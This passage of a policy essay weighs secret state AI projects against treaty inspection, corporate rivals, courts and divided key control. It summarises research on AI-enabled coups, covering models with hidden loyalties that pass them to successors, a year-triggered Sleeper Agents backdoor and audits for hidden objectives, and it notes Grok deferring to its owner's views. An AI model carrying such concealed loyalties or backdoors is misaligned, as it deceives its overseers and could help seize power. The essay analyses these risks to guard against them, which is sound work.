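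*White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who called the decision "baffling". But Semafor's columnist argued that there is not yet much to hide, because nobody knows how to certify a model as safe. That may well be true, but it is a reason to publish, since outsiders can't help improve tests and procedures they have never seen. The secrecy could also make the system less effective. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies were worried that developers who had not been briefed would not volunteer for reviews they knew nothing about.

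The framework also tests whether legislators can supply the missing scrutiny. In August Congress began asking why the testing centre had stopped publishing. In October two Democratic senators demanded to know how much the industry had influenced the framework, which was still unreleased (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents on the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

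If senators and litigants could not obtain an unclassified procedure in several months, they would probably learn even less about a classified training run. But they could send letters and file a suit only because they knew the framework existed, which is one reason that hiding a project altogether is much worse than hiding its details.

The companies have since promised slightly more outside checking. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a White House meeting on 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, and to aim for a meeting of independent board members by 31 January 2027 to review their compliance with the voluntary accord. The auditors could become the kind of reviewers a closed project needs if they are allowed to report their findings to someone other than the company that hired them.

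### Why a closed laboratory looks like a violation

Domestic reviewers, however good, do not reassure a foreign government. For example, two years into a halt treaty with China, the United States could have two windowless buildings in Nevada, each holding 20,000 H100 chips and drawing about 26 megawatts. Government scientists could be running permitted safety tests on old models in one building while training a model that the treaty forbids in the other. The US government would say that the work in both is lawful and that the details are secret.

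Chinese analysts can count the trucks, cooling units and guards, but these are the same at both sites. If the analysts initially thought each site had a 20% chance of violating the treaty, they should still think so, because nothing they saw was more likely at a site that violates the treaty than at one that complies.

They could ask to send inspectors inside. A cheating laboratory would refuse, but if secrecy is normal, most honest ones would too. Suppose they start with a 20% suspicion that a laboratory is cheating. If 80% of honest laboratories would refuse inspection, a refusal raises that suspicion only to about 24%. If only 10% would, it rises to 71%. Every lawful project that insists on secrecy therefore makes unlawful ones harder to detect.

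Suspicion of this kind has done harm before. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the United States had no means of proving it. Soviet officials appear to have assumed that the programme continued in secret, and this was one of their reasons for expanding their own.

The MIRI draft would make a closed laboratory unlawful, because owners would have to switch off any large cluster whose use inspectors could not confirm. A government could still keep the weights and many other details from inspectors, but it could not hide the existence of its large clusters or the general purpose of their work. Exempting one secret state project would again allow development that inspectors could not check, and the other side would demand its own exemption.

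### How openness can itself defeat a treaty

States have good reasons to resist inspection even when they mean to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance but not so much that it endangers the state being watched. They attribute the failure of arms control to this problem in three very different settings: Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these settings account for almost 40% of the world's military build-up over two centuries.

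A state and its rival can make a deal only if the state can safely allow enough openness to satisfy the rival. Better inspection technology helps if it reduces the openness required, for example by letting the state prove compliance while revealing less, but not if it merely lets inspectors see more.

Iraq shows why *s* can be low. In the 1990s American intelligence used the United Nations inspections there to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. An inspector with access to a data centre could likewise use that access to spy.

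*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains that inspectors need more access when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike, and that this access exposes more when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both problems. The same chips could be running a hospital's chatbot or planning an air campaign, so *m* is high. The records that would show which they are doing also contain the hospital's and the air force's secrets, so *s* is low.

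Resident inspectors like those at Votkinsk ease part of this conflict. At a data centre, they could count racks, read power meters and make sure that an idle cluster stayed idle without learning much beyond the site's size. Checking the work itself is harder. Privacy-preserving checks might eventually let inspectors confirm that the work is permitted without reading it, but such checks could not easily enforce a ban on research, because an inspector has to understand a forbidden idea to recognise it.

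Joint staffing goes further. If Chinese engineers worked as full team members in an American laboratory, and American engineers did the same in China, neither government could easily start a forbidden training run in those laboratories. No one would need special devices to confirm what the chips were doing. Engineers from both countries would also learn of failures at once, which would restore some of the criticism that secrecy removes.

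The drawback of a joint project is that both sides learn the methods, and nobody can make an engineer forget them. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up jointly in the early 1970s, shows the risk. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took Urenco's centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and they became the basis of the country's enrichment programme. Later agreements let plants in France and the United States use such centrifuges as "black boxes", without the operators learning how to make them. That works for a machine with one known purpose, but with AI the other side needs to check what happens inside the box.

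Joint staffing therefore suits a laboratory that rival governments own together and use for permitted work, but not a national project meant to keep one country ahead, because foreign colleagues would learn the methods that give that country its lead.

Whether governments accept such intrusion also depends on domestic politics. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible. States that expect a rival to cheat may then take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. The missile treaty that put inspectors at Votkinsk fits this account. Soviet leaders had refused intrusive inspections for decades, but Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to them less than three years after taking power.

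## Whether governments can be trusted with sole access

Gorbachev inherited a state that had refused inspectors for decades and reversed the policy within three years. A new leader can change a government for the worse just as quickly. That bears on the argument's seventh premise, that the custodian deserves trust, which breaks down into four questions:

1. *Competence.* Can the custodian do the work without causing the accident it is meant to prevent?
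2. *Intention.* Does it want to use the technology for the public good?
3. *Correction.* Can somebody else stop it when it goes wrong?
4. *Succession.* Will the people who take over later be like the people in charge now?

A government can have good intentions, competence or openness to correction without having all three. In 1976 American officials vaccinated about 45 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and about 450 of them developed a paralysing nerve disease. The officials meant well and misjudged the danger, but they stopped the vaccinations within weeks of the first reports of the disease. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, was very good at its job of keeping one party in power, and nobody outside the party leadership could correct it.

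Succession is the easiest of the four to forget. Americans who answered the 1940 census had a legal promise of confidentiality. Congress lifted that protection in March 1942, and the following year the Census Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. A 20-year project will be run under at least three presidents. If each has a 90% chance of being a trustworthy custodian, there is a 73% chance that all three will be.

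### How AI could help a few people seize power

The most serious danger from bad intentions is that a small group could use advanced AI to take over the state. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the British research group Forethought, describes three ways in which AI could make a coup easier.

One way AI could make it easier for a leader to seize power is by replacing people who might refuse to take part. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners attempting a coup wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building. Its officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days of starting. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, police and officials would remove this obstacle if they obeyed a single leader. They would also make a plot easier to hide by reducing the number of people involved. If each participant has a 1% chance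 of exposing it, a plot that needs 500 people has less than a 1% chance of staying secret, compared with 82% for one that needs 20.

A state project is especially exposed to this danger because the government already commands the army and employs the officials. If the project is secret, soldiers and officials may not learn that their leaders can do without them until it is too late to refuse. Replacing an army would take large numbers of capable robots, though, so AI would probably take over surveillance and office work first.

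The second way is *hidden loyalties*. Someone who controls training could build a model that behaves normally in tests but secretly serves one person. If the model then helps train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Part of this is already possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

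Auditors can sometimes find such things. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. The team that failed was the only one that could use the model but not see its weights or training data, which a secret project would withhold from outsiders. The test was probably also easier than a real audit, since the teams knew they were looking for something and no intelligence agency had tried to hide it.

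The third way is through exclusive access to the strongest capabilities, such as hacking, weapons design and strategic planning. A few people could set thousands of copies of an expert model to work on a plan while their opponents had nothing comparable. A state monopoly would make it illegal for opponents to have a comparable model, and because of secrecy they would not know what the state's models could do.

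Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against all three:

- Developers should train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power, including models that the government uses.
- No single official should command enough military AI for a coup, and the armed forces should buy their systems from several suppliers.
- Independent auditors should look for hidden loyalties, and security should be strong enough to stop insiders tampering with a model.
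- Several independent bodies should have access to the strongest capabilities, and developers should disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power.

They would also avoid centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and would design any single project to resist a coup.

The rule that a model must obey the law is probably the hardest safeguard to write. In a constitutional crisis, two people may each claim to be the lawful president. If the model obeys the wrong one, it helps a coup, and if it refuses both, it may disarm the legitimate government. The last safeguard, giving several independent bodies access, is easier to define, but a government cannot give them access to a project whose existence it denies.

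No one has yet used AI to carry out a coup of this kind, so the case rests on reasoning about what AI could do. The risk matters even if such a coup is unlikely, because a ruler with machines that follow orders would be much harder to remove than earlier dictators, who had to keep their generals content.

### One project or several

The fear of a coup conflicts with a common argument for a single project, that more projects mean more chances for something to go wrong. If each of five independent projects has a 2% chance of causing an irreversible accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 10%. Five projects would then be safer than one only if the single project were about five times as likely to cause an accident as each of the five.

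Misuse is different because rivals can fight back. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the leaders of each project have a 2% chance of trying to seize power, and a project without rivals would succeed 80% of the time. One project then carries a 1.6% risk of a successful seizure. With five projects, an attempt is about five times as likely, so five are safer than one only if rivals reduce the chance of success from 80% to less than about 17%.

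Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives three reasons why rival projects might limit the concentration of power. Competitors have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a reason to expose it. They also compete to sell their best models, which gives the rest of the world more power. Finally, the American government has only one president and limited attention, so it will merge more closely with each project if there are fewer of them.

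A single project could imitate some of this by letting companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But a company in a competitive market has to sell access to survive, whereas a monopoly's managers could decide to stop.

Forethought considers it unclear whether having one project instead of several would reduce the risk of theft. Several projects give a thief more security systems to attack, but a single project is a more valuable target and may attract more serious attacks sooner. Some weaknesses also grow with the number of staff and buildings rather than the number of projects. Forethought thinks the American government could secure several projects if it wanted to.

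Its best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, because of the concentration of power, but it is very unsure. The researchers say they would change their minds if:

- only a single project could be secured well enough;
- regulation could not restrain a race between companies;
- China would not speed up in response;
- somebody designed a convincing way to stop a central project from ignoring its own rules.

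The answer also depends on which disaster seems more likely. The researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. Someone who puts it at 50% has much more reason to accept a monopoly, provided the monopoly would develop AI more slowly.

They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is larger than the difference between one project and several. For example, a central project could do only the initial training and the safety tests, then share models slightly behind the best with several companies. Or several companies could keep developing AI under a common body that had to approve each much larger training run. Both designs seem better than unregulated competition or an unchecked monopoly. A secret state project could not follow the first design, because it would have no companies to share models with, and it is much closer to the monopoly.

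### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government showed how it reacts when a supplier tries to limit its use of AI. Most of the undisputed facts appear in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which decided one of Anthropic's two lawsuits.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's main model, since 2024. The terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon kills without a person's approval. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law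 was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders, not a company through its terms of service, should decide how the armed forces use a tool within the law. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said Anthropic had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that a commander cannot plan around a critical supplier that reserves control over lawful operations.

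On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that the company is both too dangerous to use and too important to lose. Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The Pentagon finalized the label in March. A day later, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

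The Pentagon had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She found no evidence that Anthropic could reach, alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else.

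On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the second law, two to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse necessary tasks. It did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law concerned "what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the May hearing, she had called the label "a spectacular overreach", as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

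The two rulings disagree more about the law than about the facts. Anthropic can't change a model it has already delivered, but it can train refusals into the next one.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could be applied to any contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by early December. For now, the Pentagon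 may exclude Claude from its own work and from the work contractors do for it, but other agencies may use Claude.

Michael still defends the label. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that in a CNBC interview on 20 November, he complained that Anthropic forbids using Claude to manage battles and develop weapons. The ban he describes is broader than the two restrictions in the court record.

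None of this shows that the Pentagon planned to spy on Americans. It wanted the freedom to do whatever the law allowed, and a voter could reasonably prefer that Congress, rather than a company, close the gaps in the law. The evidence on whether misuse of power gets corrected is more worrying. One judge found that the government had used its security powers to make an example of a critic. She provisionally blocked its measures in late March, but the label under the second law is still in force. Even that partial correction happened only because an outside company could refuse, speak publicly and sue. Engineers in a government laboratory could resign but could not withhold the model.

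The dispute also reveals a problem with safeguards against coups. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want models that refuse to help seize power. Under the majority's reasoning, a refusal that a supplier trains into a model can count as a risk even if the supplier's motives are good. A ban on helping coups should be compatible with "all lawful uses", but only if the model's refusals match the Pentagon's view of what is lawful. The judges also feared that a supplier could hide something inside what one of them called a "black box", but the officials running a state laboratory could do the same.

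### The accord of 29 September

The administration was much gentler with the companies over safety. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe a White House meeting at which Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary agreement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

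1. They monitor what their models can do, whether the models are aligned, and whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it again.
4. Independent members of the company's board receive all the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, 2026), but it has no legal force, and each company arranges its own audit. Trump defended it by saying that the companies understand they have to police themselves. The text allows the steps to be made law later. Musk called the arrangement "grading each other's homework", which he thought was better than companies grading only their own (Hürriyet Daily News, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, 2026).

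Backing independent audits was still a real change for this administration. In *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, Eastland recalls that officials had distrusted the groups best able to do such audits, and that Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

The accord is weak evidence about intention, since a government may honestly believe that companies know best how to check their own models. It is better evidence about competence, because a government that leaves audits to the companies gets little practice at auditing. If it then took over a frontier laboratory, the first one it had to audit would be its own. The accord, which asks only for a promise on safety, also contrasts uncomfortably with February, when the administration threatened compulsion to get unrestricted use of a model. The June export-control directive is an exception,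 because there the administration used compulsion for what it described as security reasons.

### Thirty years of telegrams

These cases are recent and public, so they are weak evidence of how a government behaves when it expects nobody to find out. An older American programme, SHAMROCK, is better evidence. In August 1945, army codebreakers asked the three main international telegraph companies for copies of messages entering and leaving the United States. The companies agreed, and the NSA later took over the programme. By the early 1970s, NSA analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month without warrants. The agency also searched intercepted messages for the names of Americans on a watch list that included civil rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War.

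The NSA stopped collecting the telegrams in May 1975, as a Senate committee under Frank Church began investigating the intelligence agencies. Church made the programme public that November. Congress then set up permanent intelligence committees, and in 1978 it required the government to get a special court's approval before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. Documents declassified decades later showed that the watch list had included Church himself and Howard Baker, a Republican member of his committee.

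SHAMROCK was competent and began with a defensible purpose, catching foreign spies, but it went uncorrected for 30 years. The reforms that followed failed the test of succession, because in 2001 President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps without the special court's approval, and the public did not find out until 2005. The Church Committee is good evidence that a democracy can uncover and end a secret abuse. But SHAMROCK's victims lost only their privacy and could still vote out the people responsible, so a late correction was possible. If a secret AI project were used to take power, Congress might no longer be able to investigate it.

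### Whether companies are any better

The telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages throughout those 30 years, so private ownership did not protect the customers. Supporters of state control can also point out that nobody elected Amodei, Altman or Musk. Hegseth made this argument when he attacked Anthropic, writing that the president and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". AI companies also keep secrets, and they have a financial reason to take risks with other people's lives. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar count company heads among the people who might attempt a coup.

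Corporate checks have also failed. OpenAI's non-profit board was meant to be able to dismiss the chief executive to protect its mission. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and within five days he was back and most of the board was on its way out. In July 2025, users of xAI's Grok 4 noticed that the model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, a crude form of loyalty to its owner whether or not anyone intended it.

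The reply is right that company heads have not earned sole access either, but that is not a reason to give it to a government. Users caught Grok because they could use it and see what it searched for, which they could not have done with a secret state model. Police, prosecutors and regulators can also act against a company that breaks the law, whereas a government controls most of the people who would have to act against it. If the government also owned the laboratory, the same leaders would control both the model and the means of force. Objections to unaccountable companies are therefore better arguments for supervising them by law, with real penalties, than for removing the only organisations besides the government that understand the technology.

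### What could bind a state custodian

Legislators have the widest powers, but they tend to use them late. The Church Committee took about 16 months to interview some 800 witnesses and review 110,000 documents. To keep up with an AI project, Congress would need its own technical staff and the same permanent access as cleared reviewers. It would also need the will to use them, which usually depends on which party has the majority. The Democrats who take over the Senate in January have a stronger motive to investigate Trump's AI policy than his own party did, but a project's managers could be almost unsupervised two years later.

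Courts can give orders that a president is supposed to obey, but only if somebody brings a case. Anthropic knew what the government had done to it, but victims of a secret programme usually don't know they have been harmed. In 2013 the Supreme Court threw out a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers and journalists who brought it could not prove that anyone had listened to them. Judges also defer to the executive in wartime, and a government running a secret AI project would probably claim to face a constant emergency. In April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Pentagon's label while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military procurement during an active conflict.

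A special court could hear cases about the project in private. The surveillance court created in 1978 is a discouraging model, since it rejected only 11 of nearly 34,000 applications up to 2012. Officials withdrew or changed many weak applications before a ruling, so the judges were less compliant than that figure suggests. But for most of that time they heard only the government's side. A court for an AI project would need a permanent opposing lawyer with full access to the evidence.

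Whistleblowers can start a case or a hearing if their warning reaches someone independent. In 2019 an intelligence official filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The inspector general judged it urgent and credible, so by law it should have gone to Congress within a week, but the acting director of national intelligence held it back for several weeks. A law for an AI project should therefore let employees go to Congress without going through an official appointed by the president.

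These three checks work after somebody has done something wrong, but dividing control of the system could prevent the wrongdoing. For example, the project's chips might run a new model only if three of five keyholders approved, with the keys spread among the executive, both parties in Congress, a court and an independent technical board. If a would-be dictator had a 20% chance of winning over each keyholder, and the chances were independent, he would have about a 6% chance of getting three keys. Absences would rarely block legitimate work. If each keyholder was unreachable 10% of the time, again independently, the project would be unable to reach three of them less than 1% of the time.

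But if the president appoints all five keyholders, the president effectively controls every key. American nuclear missiles have the same weakness, because the two officers who must turn their keys together must both obey the same president. The keys also protect only the chips that require them, so someone who copied the weights to other machines could run the model without the keyholders. Divided control is still the most promising check on a sudden seizure of power, because it does not depend on anyone finding out in time.

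Foreign inspectors are the only check that a president can't appoint, dismiss or prosecute, though he can expel them. A treaty would provide them, and their departure would warn the country's own citizens as well as its rivals. But they would be little use against domestic abuse. An inspector who counts chips and checks the size of training runs cannot tell whether a permitted model is compiling lists of the president's critics. A treaty could add audits of models for hidden loyalties, since other governments also have reason to fear a single ruler with obedient AI. But auditors would need access to the weights and training data that a state would least want foreigners to see. A foreign government might also be content with a dictator who kept to the treaty.
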